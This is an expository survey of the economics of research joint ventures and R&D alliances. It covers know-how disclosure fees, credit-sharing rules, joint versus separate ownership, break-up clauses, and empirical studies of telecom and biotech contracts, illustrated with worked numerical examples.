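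Faking does even more damage when the fee is due on delivery. In the additive example, a firm that gives the real warning for a fee of 15 gains 10, because the warning costs it 5 in lost profit. If it can pass off a worthless tip as the real warning, it gains the full 15. It will therefore always give the worthless tip, so its partner will refuse to pay for any tip.

A fee due on success helps, because a real warning makes success more likely. If the fee is 30, the firm can expect to gain 13 from a real warning and only 12 from a worthless tip, so a firm that knows something useful will reveal it. But a firm that knows nothing useful can still expect to gain 12 by giving a worthless tip. The partner gains 7 from a real warning and loses 12 from a worthless tip, so it will sign only if it thinks there is at least a 63 per cent chance that the other firm has something useful to reveal.

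The assumption is more reasonable for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A partner can often test a new method quickly, but to check a warning that an additive corrodes the casing after a few hundred charges, it may have to repeat much of the experiment that the warning was meant to make unnecessary.

### When each partner knows something

Firms often form a research joint venture because each knows something the others do not. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that it may then be unclear which firm revealed the most and should therefore collect the fees.

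d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (1998), in *Knowledge as a public good*, extended the analysis to such ventures. Each firm reveals some or all of its knowledge, uses what the others have revealed and then chooses an effort that nobody else can see. Payments depend on what each firm disclosed and on which firms succeeded. Under certain conditions, payments exist that produce full disclosure and efficient effort while distributing exactly what the innovation is worth. Holmström's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns contracts in which pay depends only on the team's total output.

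The conditions are strict. Each firm's research must either succeed or fail, and success must be worth the same whichever firm achieves it. A firm must also be unable to infer anything about what the others know from what it knows itself. Two battery makers that have tested the same popular additives would probably violate this condition, because a firm that had found a dead end would suspect its rival had found it too.

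d'Aspremont and colleagues can also guarantee only that firms are willing to sign before they acquire their knowledge. A firm that later turns out to hold the most valuable know-how may regret having signed. And although they prove that suitable payments exist, they leave open how to construct them, so a lawyer could not simply copy the payments into an agreement.

Without a suitable contract, firms that each have private know-how may not cooperate at all. In one version of Rosenkranz's model, firms must do a minimum amount of research and compete for the patent in an auction whose winner pays the second-highest bid. She finds that non-cooperation can be the only equilibrium in this version when a firm gives away a great deal by disclosing its know-how while its partner does not.

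Firms may also differ in abilities they cannot pass on. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, Gandal and Scotchmer examined whether a joint venture can make each firm choose the right level of effort given its ability, which only that firm knows. Solving that problem would assign work well but would not make any firm reveal a secret.

Instead of forming a joint venture, firms can license their discoveries to each other. Perez-Castrillo and Sandonis (1997) studied disclosure inside ventures in *Disclosure of know-how in research joint ventures*. In *Research joint ventures vs. cross licensing agreements*, Pastor and Sandonis (2002) then compared ventures with cross-licensing when research is uncertain and firms have private information. They found that the joint venture provides incentives more efficiently. Lahmandi-Ayed, however, finds that cross-licensing may be better for society than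 a venture whose members act as a cartel. The two findings are compatible, because an arrangement can give partners good incentives and still serve their customers badly.

### Paying the discoverer more

Contracts can also divide the credit for a discovery unequally. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, studies Bonatti and Hörner's problem, in which partners do not know whether their approach can work and put in too little effort if they share the reward equally. Each partner can spend its effort on the joint research or on ordinary business with a known return. Wu finds that a contract based only on who makes the discovery can restore efficient effort, even if the partners cannot see one another working.

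Under the efficient contract, a discovery by someone else leaves a partner exactly as well off as if it had continued its ordinary business. A partner that gained from others' discoveries would be tempted to let them do the work, while one that lost from them would keep working on a failing project for fear that someone else would succeed.

Suppose two firms can each earn $1 million a year from ordinary business, and a breakthrough would raise their combined profit by $5 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that increase is worth $50 million today. If the approach can work, one firm working full time has roughly a 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year. The firms should stop their research when they think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the approach can work, because a year's research by one firm then has about a 2 per cent chance of gaining them $50 million.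 That chance is worth about $1 million, the same amount the firm would earn from a year of ordinary business.

If the firms split the $7 million equally, a breakthrough raises each firm's profit by only $2.5 million a year. Each firm is then unwilling to continue alone once the estimate falls below 20 per cent, so they abandon some research worth doing. If the discoverer gets everything, a firm continues alone until the estimate reaches about 8 per cent, which is too long. Under the efficient contract, the discoverer gets $6 million a year and the other firm $1 million, and each is willing to continue until the estimate reaches 10 per cent.

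This rule is simple because the amount the other firm should get does not depend on the number of partners or how quickly they can expect a breakthrough. Wu shows that if the contract cannot depend on who made the discovery, it can depend on how hard each partner was working when the breakthrough came. The partners then end up with equal rewards, and nobody needs a record of everything they did before, but somebody still has to prove how hard they were working at that moment.

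The rule works even if the partners have different amounts of staff or equipment to contribute, but it fails if some are more productive than others, because a single bonus for discovery cannot give them all the right incentive. The rule is also harder to apply in joint laboratories, where chemists from both firms may have contributed to the same discovery and each firm may claim the credit.

Wu's partners also have no private know-how to share. If they did, a large bonus for the discoverer could discourage them from sharing it. A firm that gives its partner a useful hint makes the partner more likely to win the $6 million a year, which would leave the firm with $1 million. Rewarding the discoverer may therefore suit partners who work separately on a well-understood problem better than partners who need each other's know-how.

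### Tacit knowledge, limited funds and renegotiation

Contracts that pay for disclosure work only if somebody can establish what each firm revealed. That is hard when the know-how is tacit, like a chemist's feel for mixtures that she cannot put into writing. d'Aspremont and colleagues assume that a court can verify the knowledge once the licensee has made an invention. They note that Bhattacharya and Ritter's earlier model assumed courts could never verify it, which made licensing impossible. In that model, a firm revealed only part of what it knew, to get better financing terms from investors.

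One reply is that a contract need not measure what every firm knows. The fees Bhattacharya and colleagues propose depend on which firm revealed the most and how much it revealed, but not on how far behind the others were. They suggest that an impartial overseer with research skills could identify the firm that revealed the most, and mention the Japanese government engineers who helped manage a chip consortium day to day. An expert who is present during the research could judge more than a court could years later, but may still struggle to compare two chemists' hunches or say how much they are worth, and cannot judge what a firm never mentions.

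Entry fees are a problem mainly for small firms, such as start-ups, which may not have the money to pay before the research earns anything. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1990), in *Sharing Productive Knowledge in Internally Financed R&D Contests*, studied ventures that must pay all rewards out of successful innovations, and found conditions under which these rewards still secure full sharing and the right amount of research. When the conditions fail in their simplified model, the best contract still produces full disclosure, but the firms' research effort is no longer efficient. Partners short of cash might also reward disclosure by letting the firm that reveals its knowledge choose a direction for future research, as Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest.

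A partner may also try to change the terms after the other has shared its knowledge. In the additive example, a partner that has heard the warning could threaten to leave the venture unless the other firm accepts a lower fee. It would lose its share of the joint results by leaving, but it would still know to avoid the additive. The firm that gave the warning has already lost some business to its partner, so it might well give in. Paying in advance would protect that firm, but the partner would then be paying for something it had not seen. If they can find an expert they both trust, they could leave the money with a third party that releases it once the expert has checked the warning.

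Some terms are easier to keep because neither side wants to break them later. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, the leader keeps its promise not to compete with a successful follower because the fee it receives depends on the follower's profit. The entry fee is harder to enforce because followers decide whether to pay it after they have seen the leader's knowledge. If a firm refuses to pay, the leader must be able to stop it from doing the research anyway. Bhattacharya and colleagues concede that controlling entry may be difficult in practice. Proving that a firm had used an idea it heard in a meeting would be even harder.

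If partners cannot write a contract that covers everything, ownership can affect what they reveal. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (1999) show in *Know-How Disclosure and Incomplete Contracts* that when such partners must decide both how much to invest in their own skills and how much know-how to disclose, joint ownership with a veto for each can be the best arrangement.

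## The view that joint ownership guards against an opportunistic partner

Partners that cannot write all their obligations to each other into a contract can set up a joint company to own the laboratory, equipment and patents. The best-known argument for doing so comes from transaction cost economics, a school of thought most closely associated with Oliver Williamson. It predicts that firms will choose the form of cooperation that minimizes the cost of negotiating and enforcing a deal.

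Chi and Roehl (1997), in *The Structuring of Interfirm Exchanges in Business Know-How*, point out that a partner can exploit an incomplete contract by holding the other firm up as well as by shirking. For example, it can demand better terms once the other firm has bought equipment useful only to the venture. They argue that a share of the profits discourages shirking, while protecting against hold-up requires control over decisions. An equity joint venture provides both and also gives each partner something to lose.

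### How a joint company protects its owners

Suppose the battery makers' joint laboratory is a year from finishing its electrolyte, and one firm wants to recall its best chemists to rescue one of its own products. Recalling them would earn the firm $6 million but reduce the value of the joint results by $16 million.

If the partner were paying the firm a fixed fee for its work, the firm would lose nothing by recalling the chemists. If the firm owns half of a joint company, it bears $8 million of the damage, so it leaves them there. But if the recall did only $10 million of damage, the firm would lose $5 million and still come out ahead, although the two firms together would be $4 million worse off. A larger share would give the firm less reason to recall the chemists, but its partner would then have a smaller share and less reason to work. Chi and Roehl conclude that the larger share should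 go to the firm whose work is harder to measure or matters more.

A contract that splits the results equally creates the same incentive, so profit sharing alone is no reason to set up a company. A company adds control. Sampson quotes a joint venture agreement between SICPA Industries and Flex Products that required a committee with equal numbers from each side to agree unanimously on each firm's tasks. Another venture, between Parlex and Shanghai Radio Factory, appointed and paid its own general manager. By contrast, when Ramtron and Fujitsu developed chip technology together under a contract, each managed the work at its own facility.

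If the battery makers' chemists work for the joint company and its manager assigns their work, neither firm can quietly move them to its own product. A firm that wants to move them has to ask, and its partner can refuse. The board has much less influence over the skill of the chemists each firm sends, or over what those chemists keep to themselves.

The joint company can also hold a stake from each partner. Suppose each firm puts in equipment worth $20 million that would sell for only $12 million elsewhere, and the company owns it until the venture ends. A partner that notices the recall can wind up the venture, which costs the offending firm another $8 million. If the recall does $10 million of damage, a chance of discovery above one in eight is then enough to deter it. Nobody has to prove anything in court, so the stake can deter conduct that is observable but not verifiable. But winding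 up the venture would also cost the partner $8 million, so it may prefer to tolerate some cheating.

These protections have drawbacks. A joint company takes longer to set up than a contract, and partners that must agree on everything decide slowly. Sampson adds that bureaucratic rules may discourage researchers from pursuing unusual ideas, and that office politics can influence which projects survive. Transaction cost economists therefore recommend a joint company only where a contract would leave the partners badly exposed to opportunism.

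### Why a veto can make both firms do less

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore also started from incomplete contracts, but their theory does not readily account for joint ventures. Gattai and Natale (2014) explain why in *Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*. In the basic model, partners invest in their project and then bargain over the proceeds. Ownership matters because it determines what each partner can do if the bargaining fails. A sole owner can keep using the asset without its partner, whereas each joint owner can stop the other from using it.

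The consequences are easy to calculate in a version of the model from Schmitz (2017), *Incomplete Contracts, Shared Ownership, and Investment Incentives*. Suppose the battery makers share a pilot production line, and each puts effort into learning how to use it. As in the earlier two-firm example, each unit of effort adds 10 to the line's value, and efficient effort is 10 for each firm. Each firm's know-how stays with its own chemists. When the work is done, one firm will take over the line and pay the other, and they will split the gain from agreeing equally.

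If each firm has a veto, neither gets anything without an agreement, so they split the whole value equally. Each stops at an effort of 5, as with any equal split, and together they create a surplus of 75 out of a possible 100.

If one firm owns the line, it can use its own know-how there even if the two fall out. It therefore receives the full 10 for each unit of its effort and chooses an effort of 10. Its partner still receives half of what the partner's own effort adds and still chooses 5. The surplus rises to 87.5. Giving the partner a veto would make the owner work less without making the partner work more, so joint ownership is never best in the basic model.

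### When joint ownership can be best

That result changes if each firm's improvements become part of the line. A sole owner could then keep its partner's improvements without paying for them, so the partner would make no effort and the surplus would fall to 50. With vetoes, the owner could not use the improvements without the partner's consent, so both firms would choose an effort of 5 and the surplus would be 75.

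Schmitz also considers shared ownership without a veto, in which each firm is guaranteed its fraction of the asset if they fall out. The table compares the surplus under each arrangement.

| Ownership of the line | Know-how stays with each firm's chemists | Improvements become part of the line |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 87.5 | 50 |
| Both firms, each with a veto | 75 | 75 |
| Both firms, half each, no veto | 93.75 | 75 |

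Well-chosen shares do at least as well as vetoes in both cases, and Schmitz proves that this holds generally in his model. The case for sharing ownership of a research company is therefore stronger than the case for requiring its owners to agree on everything. The example also has only one asset. Gattai and Natale point out that if each firm can own the equipment it works on, separate ownership is better than joint control, even when improvements become part of the equipment.

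Other changes to the basic model can also favor joint ownership. A firm that expects to bargain later has a reason to spend time improving its position outside the venture, for example by having its chemists learn things that are useful mainly in its own business. According to Gattai and Natale, Cai showed that joint control can be best when this work competes with work for the venture, because a firm that cannot leave with the asset gains less from preparing to leave. If the firms invest in turn and their contributions reinforce each other, the first may work harder under joint ownership because it knows that its partner will then have a reason to contribute.

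Halonen found that joint ownership can also keep partners honest in long relationships. It gives them weak incentives once they stop trusting each other, so they have more to lose from a breakdown. But it makes cheating more profitable as well, and the fear of a breakdown outweighs that temptation only under certain conditions.

A similar question of timing arises when firms disclose know-how. In an earlier paper, Rosenkranz and Schmitz favoured joint ownership with vetoes when disclosure matters. They later found that partners can start with joint control, which encourages disclosure, and then move to separate ownership.

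Joint ownership may also protect a project from its parent firms. Berardi and Seabright (2010), in *Joint Ventures as a Commitment Device Against Lobbies*, argue that when a research project starts to earn money, other divisions of the parent firm will want to spend it, even though early success is a good reason to invest more in the project. A parent that owns half of the venture receives only $1 million of every $2 million paid out, so it has less reason to take money out, and the project is more likely to keep its funding. Berardi and Seabright report that survey data from 27 countries fit their prediction that organisations under heavy lobbying pressure choose joint ventures more often.

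### Agreeing in advance how to break up

Partners know their venture will probably end, and the terms of the break-up affect what they do beforehand. Minehart and Neeman (1999), in *Termination and Coordination in Partnerships*, study ventures in which one firm is better placed to exploit the results. The pair does best if the weaker firm directs its research towards what the stronger one can use. But the weaker firm can instead pursue results that are more valuable to itself and less valuable to its partner. Both kinds of research take the same effort, so the model is more about whose interests the weaker firm serves than how hard it works.

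Minehart and Neeman compare two common ways of ending a partnership. Under the shotgun rule, one firm names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. Under price competition, both firms bid, and the higher bidder buys the other's share at the price it bid.

Suppose the results could be worth anything up to $200 million to the stronger firm and up to $100 million to the weaker one, with every value equally likely. Each firm learns only its own figure. The weaker firm owns a quarter of the venture, values the results at $40 million and has to name the price. Its best choice is a price that values the whole venture at $45 million. If it owned half, the best price would value the venture at $70 million, because the firm would have more to sell and less to buy. A larger share therefore lets the weaker firm collect more of the value its work creates for its partner, and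 gives it a better reason to follow the partner's agenda.

The higher price has a drawback. If the results are worth $60 million to the stronger firm, it will sell at $70 million, and the results will go to the partner that values them at only $40 million. A quarter is the best share for the weaker firm if the only aim is to get the results to the firm that values them more. The weaker firm needs a larger share if it would otherwise follow its own agenda.

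With the right shares, the shotgun rule achieves at least 96.5 per cent of the possible joint profit in this example. Price competition does slightly better when the weaker firm has little to gain from its own agenda. When that firm has a lot to gain, no division of shares keeps it on the common agenda under price competition, and the pair achieves at most 87 per cent. Minehart and Neeman therefore expect research joint ventures to use the shotgun rule, since the work of experts is hard to observe, but they do not test this prediction.

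They also assume that either firm can afford to buy the other out. A start-up that could not pay for its partner's half would be afraid to name a high price, because the partner might choose to sell. A buy-out also does not recover everything of value, because the buyer gets the patents and equipment but the seller's chemists leave with whatever they have learned.

Schmitz's model also gives a reason for the weaker firm to start with more of the shares. If improvements become part of the asset, and each unit of effort makes the asset worth 10 more to one firm but only 5 more to the other, the second firm should start with two-thirds of the shares. Otherwise it would have too little reason to improve an asset that its partner will eventually own.

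### Evidence from telecommunications alliances

Sampson tested the transaction cost view on 464 research alliances that began between 1991 and 1993 and involved makers of telecommunications equipment. Only 65 were equity joint ventures, and in the other 399 the partners relied on a contract.

Sampson first estimated what made partners choose equity. They chose it more often when there were three or more of them, when they wanted to develop next-generation technology, and when at least one came from a country with a weak legal system. According to Sampson, earlier studies by Pisano (1989) and Oxley (1997) found that partners were more likely to share equity when they did more than one kind of work together, such as production as well as research. Later work by Oxley linked weak protection of intellectual property to closer forms of control. Sampson found the same link, but it disappeared once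 she accounted for the general quality of the legal system.

Such findings show that firms choose as the theory predicts, but not that they benefit from doing so. To test whether they benefit, Sampson used each alliance's predicted probability of choosing equity as a measure of how risky a contract would be. In her main comparison, she classed an alliance as mismatched if it used a contract when this probability was above 60 per cent, or equity when it was below 40 per cent. She then counted the patents that each firm applied for over the next four years, giving more weight to those that later patents cited.

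The median firm in a mismatched alliance could expect a weighted count of 135 patents. With the form that the theory recommends, it could have expected 220, or about 62 per cent more. (The paper's introduction gives 138 per cent, which matches the average of the percentage gains that Sampson calculates separately for low-risk and high-risk alliances.)

Almost all of the difference came from firms that used equity when they did not need it. In low-risk alliances, the median firm that chose equity had an expected count of 26, against 107 under a contract. In high-risk alliances, the median firm that chose a contract had an expected count of 109, against 113 with equity, a gain of only 4 per cent. This gain was 12 per cent when Sampson divided all the alliances at a probability of 50 per cent.

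Sampson suggests that bureaucracy may harm research more than opportunism does, or that partners under a contract find other ways to protect themselves. She also notes that equity ventures may take on longer projects, whose patents would come too late for her to count.

The estimates are less precise than they look. Sampson counted all of each firm's patents, since she could not tell which came from the alliance. Her model of how partners choose is also weak. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, it predicts 86 per cent of the choices correctly, the same share as guessing that every alliance uses a contract. Probably few alliances had a high enough predicted probability to count as high-risk, in which case the small gain from equity is estimated from few cases.

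Another of her results fits the theory poorly. Partners chose equity more often when there were more than two of them, supposedly because large groups are hard to monitor. But firms in equity ventures with more than two partners had about 79 per cent fewer weighted patents than firms in ventures with two, other things being equal. In ventures governed by a contract, the number of partners made no significant difference.

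### Firms choose equity where they expect trouble

Simply comparing the results of joint companies with those of contracts would be misleading. Suppose a risky project yields 50 patents under a contract and 60 under a joint company, while a safe project yields 100 under a contract. If firms use joint companies for risky projects and contracts for safe ones, the data will show 60 patents for joint companies and 100 for contracts. Joint companies will appear to reduce patenting, even though each one raised its project's yield from 50 to 60.

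Sampson tried to remove this bias with a method developed by the economist James Heckman, which uses the model of how partners choose between contracts and equity ventures to estimate how far unrecorded differences between alliances affect the results. The correction made no significant difference for contracts but a large one for equity ventures, where firms that had chosen equity for unrecorded reasons tended to patent less. One would expect this if partners could foresee trouble that the data do not record. But the correction depends on the same model of choice, so the model's weaknesses affect it too.

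Even a perfect correction would not show why equity worked. Chi and Roehl object that studies often use equity as a single measure, although it affects both how partners divide the profits and who makes the decisions. If equity ventures do better, either could be the reason. A patent count also doesn't show whether a partner worked harder or was better at using what it received.

### Sharing less instead of owning more

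Firms that fear leakage, meaning that a partner learns more than they agreed to share, can also narrow the project. The battery makers could, for example, test the safety of electrolytes together and each keep its work on electrodes to itself. Oxley and Sampson found in 2004 that partners that compete directly tend to limit the scope of their alliances in this way, since even a joint company may not give them enough protection to share more.

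Partners can also divide the work so that each handles a separate stage and sees little of how the other does its part. Sampson mentions this as one reason contracts may have done almost as well as equity in the high-risk alliances she studied. This division protects know-how, but it also gives each firm more room to shirk because its partner observes less of its work.

Sampson found that partners with narrow projects, which only developed new products from existing technology, used equity more than partners with somewhat more ambitious plans. She had expected the opposite. She suggests this may be because the narrow projects more often crossed national borders, which made them harder to coordinate.

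## The view that staged payments and control rights do the work

Partners can divide control over a project by contract, without setting up a company together. The contract can release money in stages and give one partner control rights, meaning the right to decide matters the contract does not settle, such as whether to end the project or how to manage its patents. The evidence for this approach comes mostly from biotechnology, where small research firms do early drug research for large drug companies. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose important deals, and even a modest alliance is important for a research firm with little revenue. Economists have therefore read hundreds of these contracts.

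### Who should own the invention

Much of this research builds on Aghion and Tirole's *The Management of Innovation* (1994). In their model, a research firm with no money works for a customer that will use the result. The research firm's effort and the customer's investment both raise the chance of success. Neither firm can specify the invention in advance, so they bargain over its price once it exists. Aghion and Tirole conclude that ownership should go to the side whose contribution matters more, but that a research firm without cash may not get it.

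Suppose a new drug would be worth $100 million. The research firm can raise the chance of finding it by e, at a cost of $100 million times e². The drug company can raise the chance by E, at a cost of $125 million times E². If the research firm owns the invention, the drug company has to buy it, and they split the value equally. The research firm then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and the drug company adds 20. After costs, the research firm can expect $16.25 million and the drug company $17.5 million.

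If the drug company owns the invention, it doesn't have to pay the research firm for it, so the research firm makes no effort. The drug company's own effort adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success, giving it an expected $20 million. If the research firm is the owner instead, the pair is $13.75 million better off, but the drug company is $2.5 million worse off. A research firm with enough money would pay the drug company $2.5 million for ownership, but one with no money has to let the drug company own the invention.

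Offering the drug company a stake in the invention would not solve this. Robinson and Stuart (2002), in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, point out that equity makes no difference in the model because the two sides would agree on a different licence fee.

The drug company should own the invention if the research firm's effort matters much less. If that effort cost five times as much, for example, the research firm would add only 5 percentage points as owner. The pair could then expect $18.75 million, less than the $20 million the drug company earns as owner.

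*The Management of Innovation* (2017), a laboratory experiment named after the model, tested these predictions on 576 participants. Ownership affected how much they invested and how they divided the revenue, as the model predicts. But the customer's reluctance to give up ownership became less of a problem when participants could communicate.

The model also leaves out the work that remains after the first discovery. *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach* (Schmitz, 2019) adds a second stage, in which the research firm develops its discovery and nobody can prove how hard it works. If the drug company owns the discovery, it has to offer the research firm a bonus for successful development, and it offers a larger one when the early results are good. This gives the research firm a reason to do good early work. If the research firm owns the discovery, it can insist on at least what it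 could earn alone, but better early results may not increase that amount.

Suppose that staged payments and control rights don't ensure efficient effort, that the research firm could earn at least half as much alone as with the drug company, and that each side is equally likely to dictate the terms. The research firm then makes 62.5 per cent of the efficient early effort if the drug company owns the discovery, but only 50 per cent if the research firm owns it. So a firm that pays for research can sometimes get more effort by keeping ownership.

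### Poor firms give up control

If Aghion and Tirole are right, research firms with more money should keep more control. Lerner and Merges (1998) tested this in *The Control of Technology Alliances* by counting how many of 25 control rights each contract gave to the company that paid for the research. The sample in their working paper was 200 contracts. Research firms with higher revenues and more financial resources gave up significantly fewer rights.

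The results for early-stage projects fit less well. In simple comparisons, research firms gave up more rights in these projects, though one might expect them to keep more control because research effort is hardest to specify at this stage. The pattern was unclear once Lerner and Merges took other factors into account.

Two of their case studies show how a company's finances affect its bargaining power. In January 1978, ALZA, a Californian drug delivery company, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy rescued it and took eight of the eleven seats on its board, 80 per cent of the votes and the right to block other alliances. ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a partner might draw out negotiations until it ran short of money, so it sold shares to the public in May 1991. The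 alliance it signed that December gave it an equal role in planning American marketing.

But Ciba-Geigy's control over decisions did not give it control over effort. ALZA's researchers bypassed Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and the two firms fought over outside projects and publications. In November 1981, Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell back its shares.

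Like Higgins's 2007 study, *The allocation of control rights in pharmaceutical alliances*, this research looks mainly at who gets which rights, so it can miss the price a firm pays for them. In a 1992 alliance with Eli Lilly to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, the biotechnology firm Repligen kept control of manufacturing in exchange for a lower royalty than the two had first planned. A count of rights would include that control but not the reduction in royalty.

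### What each part of a contract does

Robinson and Stuart examined 126 contracts from 1990 to 1998 (the version published in 2007 covers 125). In each, a small firm did genomics research for a larger client, usually to find "targets", the molecules in the body on which a new drug might act. One was a five-year agreement, made in October 1997, between the research firm CuraGen and Biogen, a larger biotechnology company.

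Of the 126 contracts, 35 started with an upfront payment, which was higher on average for more advanced projects. Biogen instead agreed to buy $5 million of CuraGen's shares when CuraGen went public and to lend it up to $10 million. Clients took shares in 81 of the deals, which is why researchers since Pisano (1989) have studied equity as a source of control. Early money lets a poor firm start work and can pay it for know-how that it has to reveal at once. It does little to make the firm work hard afterwards, because the firm keeps the money however hard it works.

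The Biogen agreement, like 56 others, set the number of full-time researchers on the project. Twelve contracts also specified their training, for example a doctorate. Sixteen named people, barred them from other projects and called for renegotiation if they left. These are the only terms that directly address a firm's temptation to send its weaker scientists. They cannot make a top scientist share her best ideas, and even the hours are hard to check. People in the industry told Robinson and Stuart that there was no formal system for monitoring such promises.

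All the contracts release money in stages, often through milestone payments, which are due when the project reaches a defined point in the research. For example, Bristol-Myers Squibb bought another $5 million of shares in its partner Cadus in 1995 after Cadus reached a research milestone.

Suppose hard work would cost a research firm $1 million and raise its chance of getting a drug into clinical trials from 20 to 30 per cent. A milestone payment of just over $10 million on entry into trials would make the work worthwhile, even if nobody watches the researchers. But a firm that works hard still gets nothing if the experiments fail.

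Royalties, a share of the eventual sales, can create the same incentive. If one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market, royalties worth just over $100 million at launch are worth about $10 million, on average, at the start of trials. But a firm that will soon run out of money may be unable to wait for them.

Royalties are better than milestone payments at discouraging firms from hiding bad news. Suppose the researchers know of a side effect that cuts the drug's chance of reaching the market from 10 to 2 per cent. The milestone payment is still worth $10 million to them if they keep quiet and the drug enters trials, but the royalties are now worth only $2 million.

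Royalties also weaken the drug company's effort. If it owes 10 per cent of sales, it won't spend 95 cents on marketing to sell an extra dollar's worth of the drug, even if the drug costs nothing to make. Many contracts therefore require the company to pursue the alliance's drugs as vigorously as its own, but whether it has done so is also hard to prove.

A steering committee oversees the work, usually with equal numbers from each side. Biogen and CuraGen required unanimous decisions. Millennium and Bayer, in a 1998 agreement, required only a majority, so a whole side had to vote together to block a decision. A committee can stop a project from shifting towards one partner's interests. Regular meetings also make idleness easier to notice, but members cannot ask about know-how they have never heard of.

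The contract also settles who will control the patents before any discovery is made. In the Millennium agreement, Bayer got exclusive rights to the targets it selected and non-exclusive rights to those it returned. Researchers who wanted to publish had to give 60 days' notice, and the other firm could delay publication while it applied for a patent. Such terms make it safer to disclose a discovery within the project, but researchers may still be able to claim that a valuable finding came from a different project.

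Finally, the contract sets out who can end the alliance. CuraGen could leave only if Biogen broke the agreement and did not fix the breach. Biogen could leave for any reason after two years, with six months' notice. In 51 of the contracts, only the client could leave at will after a certain date, and in another 16, only the client could do so at any time. The client's right to leave limits how long a research firm can be paid for poor work, but it also exposes a hard-working firm to changes in the client's plans. Repligen's drug entered human trials within thirteen months, and Lilly extended the project in June 1995 but cancelled it three months later because Lilly's priorities had changed.

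### Why the right to leave can keep researchers on task

*Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) reports executives' accounts that drug companies worry about research firms spending the drug companies' money on other projects. In 1993, for example, the biotechnology firm Alkermes sued its partner Cortex, alleging that Cortex's work on a drug for spasms of the brain's blood vessels violated Alkermes's exclusive right to develop treatments for neurological disorders.

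Research firms have other projects. Firms in Lerner and Malmendier's sample had signed an average of 6.4 other research agreements in the previous three years, 4.8 of which involved similar technology. Their scientists may also care more about academic success than the client does. In a random sample of 100 contracts, the research firm's patent cited about 27 non-patent sources, mostly scientific articles, while the client's cited about 14. These figures show that researchers have the opportunity and perhaps the motive to divert effort, but they don't measure how often researchers do so.

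If the partners already have a particular drug in mind, they can list the experiments they want. Otherwise, Lerner and Malmendier propose giving the client both the right to end the alliance whenever it likes and the right to the patents if it does, including those on side discoveries.

Suppose a drug will be worth $100 million to the client if the researchers concentrate on it, but only $60 million if they divert effort to other work. Diverting effort raises the value of their other discoveries from $10 million to $30 million. If the client has no termination right, the researchers divert effort, and the client gets $60 million before research costs.

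Now suppose the client can leave with all the patents. Without the researchers' help, it can get only 70 per cent of the drug's value and only 20 per cent of what the other discoveries would be worth to the researchers. The contract also requires the client to pay them $12 million if it decides to continue.

| | Client continues | Client leaves with the patents |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers concentrated on the drug | Client $88m, researchers $22m | Client $72m, researchers nothing |
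| Researchers diverted effort | Client $48m, researchers $42m | Client $48m, researchers nothing |

The client continues if the researchers concentrate on the drug. If they divert effort, leaving is just as good for the client as continuing, and Lerner and Malmendier assume that it then leaves. The researchers therefore do better to concentrate on the drug. Without the $12 million, the client would continue even after the researchers had diverted effort, and they would know it. The $12 million works rather like a milestone payment, except that it falls due when the client chooses to continue.

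The contract must also stop the client from leaving once the researchers have done everything it wanted. If the client could realise 99 per cent of the drug's value alone, it would gain $1 million by taking the patents and leaving, so the contract has to make it pay more than $1 million to leave.

The threat's main weakness is that both sides would want to withdraw it once the researchers have diverted effort, because the results are then worth $90 million in total if the alliance continues but only $48 million if the client leaves. The simple version of the model rules out renegotiation, but real firms would be tempted to strike a new deal, and researchers who expected one would have less to fear.

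Lerner and Malmendier tested their prediction on 580 contracts from 1980 to 2001. About 37 per cent did not specify a drug candidate. Of these, 15 per cent gave the client both the right to leave and broad rights to the patents, compared with 9 per cent of the other contracts. After adjusting for factors such as the research firm's finances and patents, they found that contracts without a specified candidate had roughly twice the odds of including this combination.

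Two further results support their explanation. The right to leave, considered without the patent rights, was no more common in contracts that lacked a specified candidate, although it should have been if clients simply wanted a way out of uncertain projects. The link between lacking a candidate and combining the two rights was also significant only among research firms with below-median income. This fits the model, in which firms that can afford a penalty may use termination rights for any kind of project, but the difference between poorer and richer firms could easily be due to chance.

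There are reasons for caution, however. Lerner and Malmendier count the right to leave over a breach as a right to leave at will, because the research firm would have to sue to challenge it. They also cannot rule out that clients demand more from firms with no promising drug to offer.

The combination is also rare, appearing in only 11 per cent of the contracts, though Lerner and Malmendier think it is more common among the small private firms that their sample largely misses. In Robinson and Stuart's sample, 75 contracts returned ownership to the research firm when the project ended, and only six gave it to the client. Some of the 75 made exceptions for cases such as a breach by the research firm. Most clients evidently rely on something other than the threat of taking the patents.

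All these studies examine firms' contracts. They show that firms worried about diverted effort and chose terms that could discourage it, but none measured whether researchers then worked harder.

### Rivals without a client

A drug company can act as the outsider that a team of rivals lacks. Unlike the budget breaker that Eswaran and Kotwal described, it has little reason to encourage failure. It avoids the milestone payment if the research fails, but it usually values the drug more than the money it would save.

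Two battery makers in a joint venture have no client to pay them for reaching milestones. If each promises the other $10 million when their electrolyte passes a safety test, the payments cancel out. If only one firm is to receive the money, they need to know which of them did the work. A government agency or foundation could pay for milestones instead, provided it cared about the results and could judge them.

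Drug development also has stages that outsiders can verify, since regulators decide whether a drug may enter human trials. This advantage matters less in early research. Almost all of Robinson and Stuart's contracts began before human trials, when the important test was often whether the client wanted to take a target further. The client's decision is still informative, because the client will have to spend its own money on development. Members of a consortium may have no customer whose decisions provide such evidence. They can set technical targets, such as a battery cell that survives 500 charges, but this is harder when nobody yet knows what a good result would look like.

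The threat to leave is also weaker in a large consortium. A drug company can stop a project by withdrawing its money, but a consortium of 40 will carry on if one dissatisfied member walks out. The others could agree to expel a member that slacks and withhold the results from it. In Europe, however, they might lose their automatic exemption from competition law if they deny a member full access to the results.

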